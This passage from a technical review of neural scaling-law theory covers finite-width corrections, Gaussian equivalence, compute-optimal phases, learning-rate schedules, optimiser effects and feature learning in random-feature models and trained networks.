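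The theorem does not cover deeper networks. Paquette and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through several architectures and found approximate power-law spectra at every layer, but the exponent changed between layers. In random fully connected networks, the spectrum became flatter with each layer. In trained networks, whose features had changed, the last layer had an exponent of 1.40 to 1.53, compared with 1.35 for the images. The theorem also does not address the target exponent a, which usually matters more for the loss on a fixed target.

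### Gaussian equivalence

The error formula assumes Gaussian features, but it often works for ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian. This is because a prediction sums small contributions from many features. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each contribution, as long as the contributions are not too dependent on one another. The regression error then depends on the features only through their covariance and their relation to the target, a property called Gaussian equivalence.

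A single ReLU unit shows how the replacement works. If its input x is a standard Gaussian variable, its output is about

0.40 + 0.5x + remainder

where the remainder has a variance of 0.09 and no correlation with x. It accounts for about 27 per cent of the variance of the output. If the numbers of input coordinates, units and examples are all large and of comparable size, the remainders of different units act like independent noise. A model with linear features and added noise therefore has the same test error as the ReLU model. With many more examples than input coordinates, the regression can start to learn from the remainders, and this particular replacement stops being accurate.

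Paquette and colleagues tested a related replacement, swapping CIFAR-10 images for Gaussian data with the same covariance. After a random ReLU layer, the two spectra agreed to within a few per cent. After a cubic activation, the spectrum of the real images was up to 30 per cent higher. For synthetic inputs made from random signs, the largest eigenvalue after the cubic activation was 0.30 times the Gaussian value. The spectra decayed similarly in every case, so in these experiments the details that Gaussian equivalence leaves out changed the spectrum's coefficients but not its exponent.

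The theory can also predict the test error from the training set alone. With an explicit ridge δ, the total error on new data, including label noise, is approximately

test error = training error · (κ/δ)²

and one can estimate κ from the kernel matrix of the training examples. If κ is three times δ, for instance, the test error is about nine times the training error. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues, which used this relation to predict scaling laws accurately for regression with the tangent kernel of a pretrained network. This is good evidence that the formulas hold beyond Gaussian data, because the prediction requires no assumption about the shape of the spectrum or the target.

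The proofs cover much less than the experiments. One well-understood case has inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a kernel that depends only on their inner product, and a number of examples that grows as a power of the dimension. Atanasov and colleagues say it is not obvious when the equivalence should hold for general kernels. The derivation by Cui and colleagues takes the number of features to infinity before the number of examples. They acknowledge that this step is not fully rigorous, but their simulations agree with the result.

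The theory is most clearly weak for low-dimensional data, and Atanasov and colleagues point to examples where it fails. If the inputs vary along a single line, every feature is a function of one number, so the features cannot fluctuate independently and the central limit theorem no longer justifies Gaussian equivalence. This weakens the derivation of the exponent s/d, which considers a growing number of examples on a surface of fixed dimension. The exponent may still be right in that setting, but it needs a justification other than Gaussian equivalence.

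## When does the exponent of one fail?

The variance-limited exponent of 1 requires a well-defined limit, a loss that varies smoothly around that limit, and a fixed amount of the other resource. Most of the known exceptions concern width. Either the exponent changes, or it stays at 1 but the correction is too large to ignore.

### Finite width can dominate the error early

Finite width can cause most of a network's error even when the width is much larger than the number of training examples. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon, Sainathan and Pehlevan measured when this happens. They trained three-layer ReLU networks on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and the target was a polynomial of the input's component along one random direction. At each setting they drew 20 training sets and 20 initialisations and trained a network for each of the 400 combinations.

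An infinitely wide lazy network has an error that falls as D^(−2) on this task. Networks of width 1,000 stayed close to that curve on small training sets but had higher error than the infinite-width network on larger ones. The team defined the onset of this gap as the number of examples at which variance over initialisations causes half the error, and found that it grows with width w roughly as √w. They attribute this to fluctuations in the trained network's kernel, which have a variance of about 1/w that more data does not reduce. The infinite-width error D^(−2) reaches this level at D = √w. For a width of 1,000 that is about 32 examples, up to a constant factor, although the network has about a million parameters.

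Averaging the predictions of 20 lazy networks brought their error close to the infinite-width curve. In a smaller test with networks of width 100, averaging the final tangent kernels and running one regression with the averaged kernel worked better than averaging predictions. With strong feature learning, the two methods performed almost equally well. Strong feature learning also delayed the onset of variance-limited behaviour. These networks beat the infinitely wide lazy network over an intermediate range of data sizes, but fell behind it with enough data.

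The onset is this early only if the target is easy to learn. If the infinite-width error falls as D^(−β), then by the same argument the onset comes at about w^(1/β) examples. For β = 0.5, a network of width 1,000 would reach it at about a million examples, as many as it has parameters.

The early bend in the data curve of linear random-feature models, which Atanasov and colleagues calculated in 2024, is a crossover of the same kind. Suppose the spectrum exponent b is 1.5, the target exponent a is 3 and the width is 1,000. Without label noise or a ridge, the error is, up to constants,

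D^(−2) + D^(−1.5) · D/w

The first term is the error at infinite width, and the second is the variance due to the random features. They are equal at D = w^(2/3), or 100 examples.

| Examples | Infinite-width term | Finite-width term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 400 | 0.000006 | 0.00005 |

At 400 examples, the model still has 2.5 times as many features as examples, but the finite-width term is eight times as large as the other term, and the data exponent has dropped from 2 to 0.5. Averaging over many draws of the features removes the finite-width term and restores the exponent of 2.

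At any fixed number of examples, the second term still falls as 1/w, so the exponent in width remains one. But this term matters even if width grows in proportion to the data. With w = 10D, it is 0.1 · D^(−1.5), so beyond about 100 examples the error falls with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2.

This crossover occurs only for targets with a > b + 1. For harder targets, both terms fall as the same power of D, and variance dominates only once D reaches a fixed fraction of the width. Atanasov and colleagues put that fraction at about 1/(1 + ℓ) for ℓ layers of random features, which is half the width for one layer and a quarter for three.

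### Random weights with a few dominant directions

The derivation of the width law assumes that all w units contribute about equally to the kernel. Atanasov and colleagues dropped this assumption by giving the random weights a covariance whose eigenvalues η_k fall as k^(−g). The kernel then becomes a weighted average of w independent random terms, with weights proportional to η_k. It fluctuates as much as an equal average of

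w_eff = (Σ η_k)² / Σ η_k²

terms. With g = 0, w_eff is simply w. With g = 0.75, a layer of 10,000 units has a w_eff of about 520, and a layer of a million has about 5,800, so a hundredfold increase in width reduces the variance only elevenfold. With g = 1.5, w_eff never exceeds 5.7, because each additional unit carries so little weight.

The exponent also depends on how many examples there are, since a larger training set makes use of weaker directions. The width correction is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), where

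Σ η_k/(η_k + κ) = D and γ = (1/D) Σ (η_k/(η_k + κ))²

These are the equations for kernel regression without a ridge, with the weights' eigenvalues in place of the kernel's. If all the eigenvalues are equal, every term in the first sum is D/w, so γ = D/w and the usual law follows.

For g between 1/2 and 1, the many weak directions dominate the first sum and set κ at about w^(1−g)/D. The second sum comes mainly from the strong directions, those with eigenvalues above κ, and there are about κ^(−1/g) of them. Dividing by D gives

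γ ∝ (D/w)^((1−g)/g)

With g = 0.75, the exponent in width is 1/3, so increasing the width tenfold divides the correction by about 2 instead of 10. This result holds only if D is well above w^(1−g). If the data stay fixed while the width keeps growing, the same equations eventually give an exponent of 2(1 − g), which is 1/2 in this example and matches the growth of w_eff. For g below 1/2, weak directions dominate both sums and the exponent is 1 again.

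When g is above 1 and the training set is large, the correction factor is approximately

γ/(1 − γ) ≈ (g − 1) + 1/(w/D − 1)

The first term does not contain w, so two random draws of the weights give different predictions even at infinite width. The deterministic limit that the law assumes therefore does not exist. Ensembling can remove the variance that remains however wide the layer is.

Structured weights also make variance set in at smaller sample sizes. In the example with b = 1.5 and a = 3, a weight spectrum with g = 0.75 moves the crossover from w^(2/3) to w^(2/5). At a width of 1,000, this lowers it from about 100 examples to about 16.

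According to Atanasov and colleagues, a fast-decaying spectrum does harm because it leaves only a few strong directions, and independent random layers cannot send the useful signal along them. Training can coordinate the layers, so the result does not imply that structured weights harm a trained network.

### Width exponents in trained networks

Trained networks have given width exponents other than 1. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues used the maximal update parametrisation (µP), which scales initial weights and learning rates so that features keep changing during training even at infinite width. They fitted a power law in width plus a constant to the loss of ResNet-18 after two passes over ImageNet and of small transformers after one pass over Wikipedia text. The fits explained over 99 per cent of the variation.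 The exponents differed between the two tasks, and the researchers judged them "significantly different" from the universal value of 1.

Variance over initialisations does not explain the result, because a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones, by a larger margin on harder tasks. The narrow networks therefore share an error that averaging cannot remove. Vyas and colleagues traced such an error in a small lazy network to the average kernel. Its eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors that training learns slowly. They found the same pattern in the final kernels of trained ResNets. This explains why narrow networks perform worse but not why the exponent differs from 1, since the shift in the average kernel at any fixed time is of order 1/w.

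Vyas and colleagues conclude that an expansion around infinite width no longer describes these networks late in training. Another possibility is that width was the bottleneck, because a narrow network trained on almost no repeated data may lack the capacity to resolve the target. The exponent would then be resolution-limited and should vary between tasks, and ensembling should help little, as they observed.

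Language models show a similar split between what narrow networks learn and what they miss. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained Llama-style transformers of increasing width and divided the fall in loss by the direction of the weight updates. The strongest directions accounted for most of the fall, and their contribution barely depended on width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training, and mattered most for hard examples. Ghosh and colleagues add that nobody can measure the exact width exponents at this scale, because the infinitely wide model is unavailable and researchers must fit power laws to finite widths.

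The other early measurement, in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), concerns the networks' internal features rather than their loss. Guth and colleagues trained image classifiers over a 64-fold range of widths, rotated each network's activations to match those of a wide reference network as closely as possible, and measured the remaining distance. This distance shrank with width at every layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier with fixed wavelet filters. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last few layers had not converged even at the largest width.

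Their theorem for random features helps to explain how different quantities can converge at different rates. The squared error of the kernel falls at least as fast as 1/w. For the features themselves, the proof guarantees only an exponent of

(b − 1) / (2(2b − 1))

where b is the decay rate of the activations' spectrum. That is 0.125 for b = 1.5 and zero as b approaches 1, the value that Guth and colleagues found in trained networks. The formula is a lower bound, and the features converged in practice even where it guarantees nothing. A slow convergence of features is thus no proof that the loss has a small width exponent.

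Newer measurements on simple networks agree better with the universal law. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the typical output error stays close to w^(−1/2) over 15 training steps, so the squared error falls roughly as 1/w. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), the exponent for the output of a toy model trained with µP is about 0.45, or 0.9 after squaring. Both networks are linear and neither learns a hard task, so these results do not contradict those for ImageNet and Wikipedia.

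The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open-weight language models. The proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere. The review cautions that an exponent near 1 does not identify the mechanism.

Atanasov and colleagues leave open whether structured weights or correlations between layers cause the unusual exponents in trained networks. The weight spectra measured by Guth and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of the structured-weights explanation. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the eigenvalues of the weight covariance fell exponentially over the directions that training had changed, and the remaining tail was left over from the random initialisation. An exponent between 1/2 and 1 would need the eigenvalues to fall as a slow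 power law. With independent layers, such fast exponential decay should also leave variance at infinite width, but these networks approached a common function.

Correlated layers are harder to analyse because the random-matrix tools behind the 2024 formulas assume independence. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) solves a case in which each row of one layer's weights may correlate only with the matching row in another layer, but training may produce other kinds of correlation. One could separate the explanations by randomising the links between a trained network's layers while keeping each layer's spectrum, then checking whether the width exponent changes.

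### The peak near the interpolation threshold

The expansion in 1/w fails completely where a model has only just enough parameters to fit its training set. With equally weighted random features, a = b and neither noise nor a ridge, finite width multiplies the error by

1/(1 − D/w) = 1 + D/w + (D/w)² + …

The width law keeps only the first two terms. This is accurate when there are ten times as many features as examples, giving 1.10 instead of 1.11, but it gives 1.5 instead of 2 with twice as many, and 1.9 instead of 11 with 1.1 times as many. The distance from the limit is proportional to D/(w − D), so its local exponent on a log-log plot is 2 at w = 2D.

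The exponent of one fails as w approaches D because regression without a ridge inverts the kernel matrix of the training examples. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix approaches zero, so a tiny fluctuation in the kernel can greatly change the predictions, which no longer vary smoothly with the kernel.

Deep networks have a similar peak in test error. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues trained fully connected networks to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten coordinates each. The error peaked sharply at the threshold size N*, and they argue that the size of the network's output diverges there as 1/(N − N*). Averaging 20 networks made the error almost constant above N*, so variance caused most of the peak.

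Their fit also shows how far the threshold can distort a measured exponent. For large N, the excess test error was approximately

6.4 · N^(−1/2) − 49 · N^(−3/4)

The formula gives an excess of 0.0150 at 10,000 parameters, 0.0115 at 100,000 and 0.0049 at a million. Below about 3,400 parameters it gives a negative excess, which makes no sense. Although the first term obeys the width law, the apparent exponent in width is 0.23 between 10,000 and 100,000 parameters and 0.75 between 100,000 and a million. A network that obeys the law at larger widths can thus show an exponent well below 1 over a limited range of widths. The same caution applies to the fits for ImageNet and Wikipedia text.

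A strong enough ridge penalty removes the peak in the linear models, and single-pass training can also avoid it. In the deep linear networks of *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025), repeating the data many times could produce overfitting peaks, but with fresh data at each step the loss fell steadily as width increased. Label noise makes repetition riskier. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on images with half the labels corrupted, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

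### Conditions for relying on the exponent

The clearest guarantee covers random features with a positive ridge. Kim proved that if the training set, depth and ridge stay fixed and the kernel's fluctuations shrink as 1/√w, the terms in the training error beyond the 1/w correction shrink at least as fast as w^(−3/2). The width needed depends on the training set, the depth and the ridge. The leading part of Kim's bound grows as the inverse cube of the ridge, so a ridge ten times weaker can require a hundred times the width for the same guarantee. In deep ReLU networks, the correction can be of order depth divided by width, so a deeper network also needs wider layers.

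For a trained network, the number of training steps and the strength of feature learning must also stay fixed. The parametrisation that leads to the lazy regime weakens feature learning as the network widens. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Vyas and colleagues, wider networks with that parametrisation learned more slowly and performed worse, whereas networks with µP approached their limit sooner. A width exponent measured under the lazy-regime parametrisation therefore mixes the effect of width with that of weaker feature learning.

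Doubling the width twice tests the law without an estimate of the infinite-width loss. If the gap between the average loss and its infinite-width value falls as 1/w, the first doubling lowers the average loss by twice as much as the second. A ratio near 2 between successive drops, over several doublings, therefore supports an exponent of 1. The formula fitted to the MNIST networks gives a ratio of 1.46 when the doublings start from 100,000 parameters, so those networks would still be too narrow.

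## What changes when training time and compute are limited?

Training usually stops because the compute budget runs out, so the number of gradient steps, t, is a limited resource like data and model size, with its own scaling exponent, α_t. In the solvable models, α_t depends on both the target exponent a and the spectrum exponent b, and a different optimiser or learning-rate schedule can change it.

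### The exponent for training time

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, followed a random-feature model through training by gradient descent. If width and data are unlimited, the modes of the target don't interfere with one another. Gradient descent shrinks the error in mode k at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ_k, so in suitable units of time

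loss(t) = Σ p_k · e^(−2λ_k t)

where p_k is again the mode's share of the target's mean square. The exponential stays close to 1 while λ_k t is well below 1 and becomes negligible once λ_k t is well above 1. Since λ_k falls as k^(−b), mode k takes a time of about k^b. By time t, gradient descent has therefore learned roughly the first t^(1/b) modes, and the power in the remaining ones is about

Σ k^(−a) over k > t^(1/b), which is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b)

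so α_t = (a − 1)/b. For a = b = 1.5 this is 1/3, and halving the loss takes eight times as many steps but only four times as many examples or features. (This 1/3 comes from the chosen a and b, unlike the fixed 1/3 that Liu and Gore propose for language models.)

The spectrum exponent b matters much more when training time and compute are limited than when data is, because a larger b gives the later modes smaller eigenvalues and so slows training.

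Time, width and data thus limit the number of modes a model can learn to about t^(1/b), w and D respectively, and the smallest limit sets the loss. A model with 1,000 features and b = 1.25 stops being limited by time after about w^b, or 5,600, units of time. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on the same idea without kernels, using patterns whose frequency falls as a power of their rank. The theory assumes how the limit grows with model size, so it supports the general picture more than any particular exponent.

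### Width early and late in training

The cutoffs explain when the width exponent should be 1. Early in training, time is the bottleneck and width is ample, so the gap to the infinitely wide model comes from random fluctuations and falls as 1/w. Late in training, width becomes the bottleneck and the loss falls as w^(−(a−1)). Bordelon and colleagues confirmed both in simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. The gap fell as 1/w after 10 to 100 units of time, and the final loss fell as w^(−0.5). Swapping the roles of width and data gave the same two exponents.

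For trained networks, they fitted the sum of a power of training time t and a power of width w. A convolutional residual network trained on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, saw each image once and gave exponents of 0.38 for time and 0.81 for width. Transformers trained on 100 million tokens of WikiText gave 0.16 and 0.76. These fits support a late width exponent below 1. But the sum has a single width exponent for the whole of training, so it can't show the exponent changing from 1 to a smaller value. The evidence for that change comes from the simulations and the early-training experiments of Bahri and colleagues.

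The model also explains why narrow networks in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues shared an error that ensembling could not remove. Every narrow model learns the weaker modes too slowly and never learns them fully. In the formulas for a fully trained model with unlimited data, variance accounts for only a third of the loss if a = b = 1.5. An ensemble of four models therefore lowers the loss by 25 per cent, while a single model four times as wide lowers it by 50 per cent. Even an infinite ensemble lowers the loss only as much as making one model 2.25 times as wide.

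When data are scarce, wider networks can overfit and end up with a higher test loss, as transformers did when trained on only 5 million WikiText tokens. In the solvable model, the gap between test and training loss starts at order 1/D, where D is the number of training examples, and grows as gradient descent reuses the same examples, so a larger data set delays overfitting. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, extended the theory to training with a penalty on large weights and random noise in the updates. They found that a finite training set makes each mode's progress depend on its own past, which slows learning. With noisy updates, the test error reaches a minimum and then rises as fluctuations in the weights accumulate, so stopping early helps.

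### Dividing compute between size and time

In this linear model w is also the number of parameters, so compute C is proportional to w · t. With ample data and a below b + 1, the loss is roughly

w^(−(a−1)) + t^(−(a−1)/b), with t = C/w

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

b · w^(−(a−1)) = t^(−(a−1)/b)

The two terms must fall in step, so t grows as w^b and C as w^(b+1). It follows that

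best w ∝ C^(1/(b+1)), best t ∝ C^(b/(b+1)), loss ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(b+1))

When a = 2 and b = 1.5, the best use of a thousandfold increase in compute is to make the model 16 times as large and train it 63 times as long, which cuts the loss 16-fold. The compute exponent is 0.4, compared with 1 for width alone. Bordelon and colleagues simulated this case and two others with a = 2, and the best losses followed the predicted exponents of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33 for b = 1, 1.5 and 2.

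A residual network linearised around its initial weights closely followed the prediction when trained to tell animals from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M. Its kernel had b of about 2 and a of about 1.15, which gives a compute exponent of 0.05. Ordinary networks, which learn features, followed a substantially different curve.

### One pass through the data

Language models usually train on most of their data only once. In a single pass with one example per step, the dataset size D equals the number of training steps t, so the data exponent is also a time exponent.

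Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from a few examples at a time. They used noisy labels and a learning rate that halves at regular intervals. For a no larger than b, the loss above the label noise is, up to constants and logarithms,

w^(−(a−1)) + D^(−(a−1)/b)

The result holds at every finite w and D, whereas Bordelon and colleagues took the other resources to infinity and derived their exponents with less rigorous methods from physics. In simulations with a = b = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 0.5 and 0.33.

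The theorem also resolves a conflict with textbook statistics, which predicts a variance term that grows with the number of parameters. SGD does produce such a term, but it can fit only about D^(1/b) modes in one pass. Parameters beyond that number are barely used, so the variance never outgrows the other two terms. Lin and colleagues suggest that language models follow a simple sum of two power laws for the same reason, and note that this formula failed in a 2023 study of models trained for up to seven passes.

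For a = b = 1.5, a single pass gives a data exponent of 1/3, while regression trained to convergence on clean labels gives 1/2. Part of this difference comes from label noise, but when a is below b, more passes can improve the exponent even with noisy labels. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) reports that, in certain regimes, test error falls faster with the number of examples under multi-pass SGD than under single-pass SGD. If language models behave similarly, the data exponent in the Chinchilla fits depends partly on how fast the optimiser works, not only on the text.

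### The phases of compute-optimal training

The sum of a width term and a time term is incomplete for easy targets. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed one-pass SGD with a constant learning rate and no label noise, and found four terms. For b above 1 they are, without their coefficients,

w^(−min(a−1, b)) + t^(−(a−1)/b) + w^(−1) · t^(−(b−1)/b) + t^(−(2b−1)/b)

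The first term is the capacity limit, the error that remains after unlimited training, and the second is the time term derived above. The capacity limit's ceiling of b agrees with the formulas of Atanasov and colleagues. Bordelon and colleagues print 2b, but the difference matters only when a exceeds b + 1.

The third term, which appears only if a exceeds b + 1, comes from feature distortion. The random projection spreads a small part of the strongest features over many weak modes, where gradient descent learns it slowly. The last term is optimiser noise, the error that SGD adds by estimating each gradient from a few examples.

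At the best model size, two of these terms are equal. Which two depends on a and b, so the possible values of a and b fall into four phases, two of which have subphases. The table gives their exponents, converted to the a and b used here.

| Phase | Values of a and b | Terms in balance | Compute exponent α_C | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | b > 1, a < b + 1 | Time and capacity | (a−1)/(b+1) | C^(1/(b+1)) |
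| II | b > 1, b + 1 < a < 2b | Time and distortion | (a−1)/a | C^((a−b)/a) |
| III | b > 1, a > 2b | Noise and distortion | 1 − 1/(2b) | C^(1/2) |
| Ib | b < 1, 1 < a < b + 1 | Time and capacity | (a−1)/2 | C^(1/2) |
| Ic | b < 0.5, a > b + 1 | Time and capacity | b(a−1)/q, with q = b² + (2−b)(a−1) | C^((a−1)/q) |
| IVa | 0.59 < b < 1, a > b + 1 | Noise and capacity | b/2 | C^(1/2) |
| IVb | 0.5 < b < 0.59, a > b + 1 | Noise and time | (1−b)(a−1)/s, with s = (2−b)(a−b) − b | C^((a−2b)/s) |

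When b is below 1, the sum of the eigenvalues diverges as the number of underlying features grows. The learning rate then has to shrink as the model grows, which changes the exponents.

With b = 1.5, the compute exponent rises from 0.2 at a = 1.5 to 0.64 at a = 2.75. From a = 3 onwards, the exponent stays at 0.67 because optimiser noise cancels any further benefit from an easier target. In Phases II and III, training until the distortion term has disappeared is never the best use of compute, because a larger model would reach a lower loss with the same compute.

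In Phases Ib, III and IVa, the best model size grows as C^(1/2) for all values of a and b. Paquette and colleagues see this as a possible universal law and as theoretical support for the Chinchilla rule of growing model size and data equally. The universality applies to how compute is divided between the two. The loss exponent still depends on a in Phase Ib and on b in Phases III and IVa.

The kernels that researchers have measured on real data also lie outside the C^(1/2) phases. All four combinations of data and kernel in the experiments of Cui and colleagues, and the linearised residual network on CIFAR-5M, have b above 1 and a below b + 1. This puts them in Phase Ia, where the best model size would grow as C^0.27 to C^0.45 for these kernels. None of them was measured on text, so a C^(1/2) phase is still possible for language models, though these measurements don't support it.

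The predictions agree well with simulations. On the boundary between Phases II and III, models with 200 to 12,800 parameters gave a compute exponent of 0.648, against a prediction of 0.643, and a best model size that grew as C^0.51 or C^0.53, depending on the fitting method. Near some other boundaries the exponents converge very slowly. Paquette and colleagues warn that these were still changing at the largest sizes they could run in a day on one A100 processor, even though the exact asymptotic law is known. A straight line fitted over a few orders of magnitude of compute can therefore give an exponent that doesn't match the asymptotic exponent of any phase.

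### Learning-rate schedules

Optimiser noise limits Phases III and IV, so a better training method should raise their exponents. With noisy labels the schedule matters in every phase. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, worked out the best possible schedule for a random-feature model that trains for T steps on fresh data with noisy labels. With a constant learning rate η and batches of m examples, the excess loss is about

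(ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + ησ²/m

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A high rate learns more modes but leaves more noise in the weights. The best constant rate falls as T grows, which costs some of the exponent. A schedule can avoid this compromise by keeping the rate high for most of the run and lowering it to zero at the end.

| Method | Exponent in T | a = 3.5, b = 2 | a = 3.5, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
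| Best constant rate, or best power-law decay | (a−1)/(a−1+b) | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Best schedule, constant batch size | (a−1)/max(a, b) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Best schedule of rate and batch size | (a−1)/b | 1.25 | 0.50 |

If a exceeds b, the best learning rate decays throughout the run. If b exceeds a, the best rate stays at the highest stable value and falls only during a final stretch. That stretch takes up a smaller share of the run as T grows. This second schedule resembles the warmup-stable-decay schedule common in language-model training. The exact shape of the decay affects only the coefficient, provided the rate approaches zero fast enough.

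The last row counts steps, not examples. When a exceeds b, growing the batch during training reduces the number of steps, but the exponent in the total number of examples remains (a − 1)/a, so the gain is in elapsed time on parallel hardware. Scheduling the momentum (the weight given to past gradients) does improve the exponent when b exceeds a, although Bordelon and Mori show this only numerically.

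The experiments on real networks test the schedules more than the exponents. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-5M with a decaying schedule, the best starting learning rate was nearly the same for short and long runs, as the theory predicts when b exceeds a. For GPT-2-style transformers with 125 million parameters, the best starting rate fell as runs grew longer, as the theory predicts when a exceeds b. But the transformers were trained with the Adam optimiser, which the theory doesn't cover.

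### Changing the optimiser

Two solvable simplifications of Adam both make the time exponent larger, because they keep updates from shrinking as the gradients do.

In *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) studied signSGD, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient component. It makes faster progress per step than SGD, by a factor of 1/√loss. If the loss under SGD falls as t^(−x), where t is the number of steps, this speedup raises the exponent to 2x/(2 − x), so an exponent of 1/3 becomes 0.4.

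Under SGD the noise fades as the loss falls, but sign updates stay the same size however small the error is, so the loss levels off at a constant learning rate. Larger models therefore need a lower rate. In Phase Ia, using the best constant rate in Kim and colleagues' formula exactly cancels the gain from sign updates, so the compute exponent is (a − 1)/(b + 1), the same as for SGD. They find a larger compute exponent in regimes where SGD noise was the bottleneck. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it further when b is large and a is not much larger than b.

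*A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) instead divides the whole gradient by its length. With large batches the gradient shrinks faster than √loss, so the acceleration is stronger and the exponent rises from x to 2x/(1 − x). For x = 1/3 the new exponent is 1, and for x = 1 the loss falls exponentially.

This acceleration is temporary. As the gradient shrinks, the effective learning rate grows until the strongest mode becomes unstable, after which the method behaves like SGD with a constant rate. In linearised residual networks trained on CIFAR-5M, the loss first fell faster, then returned towards the slower rate. Normalisation left the exponents for width and data unchanged because it affects how fast the model reaches its limit, not the limit itself. The optimiser may therefore influence an exponent fitted to losses partway through training,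 but it should not influence one fitted to converged losses.

### One curve shape with many possible exponents

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that within each task, the whole training curves of all model sizes nearly coincided after rescaling. They divided each model's compute by its final compute and its reducible loss by its final reducible loss. The models were transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on sequences made from CIFAR-5M images and on records of chess games, and simpler networks trained on a synthetic regression task. Each model trained for its compute-optimal number of tokens.

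The rescaling forces every curve to end at 1, so only agreement earlier in the run is informative. In runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between model sizes over a large final part of training were smaller than the random variation between repeated runs of one model. Dividing by each run's own final loss helps make the differences this small, because it cancels fluctuations that persist until the end of the run.

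A sum of power laws is enough to produce the collapse when the learning rate is constant. Suppose the reducible loss is t^(−α_t) + N^(−α_N). At the compute-optimal stopping point the two terms have a fixed ratio, so after a fraction x of training the rescaled loss is

(ρ · x^(−α_t) + 1)/(ρ + 1), with ρ = α_N/α_t

At a given fraction of training, the ratio of a model's loss to its final loss depends on both exponents, a and b, but not on model size N. In a random-feature model with a = b = 1.5, this ratio is 1.6 at every model size after an eighth of training. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, it is 2.8. The scaled loss curves in each family therefore collapse perfectly onto one curve, but this curve differs between the two families because their exponents differ.

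The word "universal" in the paper's title thus refers to model sizes within one family, trained on one kind of data with one schedule. It doesn't mean that different data sets share an exponent. Even on a given task, each learning-rate schedule produced its own curve. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the schedule changes gradient noise by the same factor at every size.

The collapse is more useful as a check on measurements, because it fails if the estimate of the irreducible loss is wrong or if the training length grows with model size at the wrong rate. In the chess experiment, raising the growth exponent from 1.02 to 1.2 visibly separated the curves but barely worsened the final losses. Qiu and colleagues propose choosing the exponent that makes the curves agree best. This would use every point of every run, whereas the usual fit uses only the few points on the compute-optimal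 frontier. So far they have tested the collapse only on small models, mostly by changing the width.

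## Does learning features change the exponents?

Nearly all the exponents derived so far are for models whose features stay fixed during training. The features of real networks usually change, so a target exponent a measured on the initial kernel only partly describes the regression problem the network ends up solving. This may be why ordinary networks on CIFAR-5M departed from the compute exponent of 0.05, while their linearised version followed it.

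Several solvable models allow features to change during training. In the model closest to kernel theory, feature learning increases the training-time exponent, but only for targets that are hard for the initial kernel.

### A kernel that grows during training

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network's initial kernel. A fixed random projection maps these to w features, which a two-layer linear network takes as input. If the inner layer is frozen, this is the random-feature model of the previous section. If it is trained, it can reweight and recombine the w features but cannot leave their span. That restriction makes the model solvable. For large widths and batches, averaging over the random projection and the random batches gives a closed set of equations for the loss.

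A target is hard for the kernel if a is below b + 1, which means that no weights with a finite sum of squares can represent it. For hard targets the time exponent changes from (a − 1)/b to

α_t = 2(a − 1)/(a − 1 + b)

For easier targets it stays at (a − 1)/b.

The reason is that fitting a hard target takes ever larger weights. In a two-layer network the gradient of each layer is proportional to the weights of the other, so growing weights speed up learning. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−x). The kernel then grows as t^(1−x), and training for a time t achieves as much as a fixed kernel would in a time t^(2−x). Since the lazy loss falls with exponent (a − 1)/b, the two descriptions agree only if

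x = (2 − x) · (a − 1)/b

Solving for x gives the formula above. If a exceeds b + 1, the weights converge and the kernel stops growing, so the coefficient improves but the exponent does not change.

The table compares the exponents for hard targets. The last row follows from balancing the width and time terms, as in the lazy model.

| Exponent | Lazy | Feature learning | Lazy, a = b = 1.5 | Feature learning, a = b = 1.5 |
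|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | (a−1)/b | 2(a−1)/(a−1+b) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Width | a−1 | a−1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Data, reused until training converges | a−1 | a−1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
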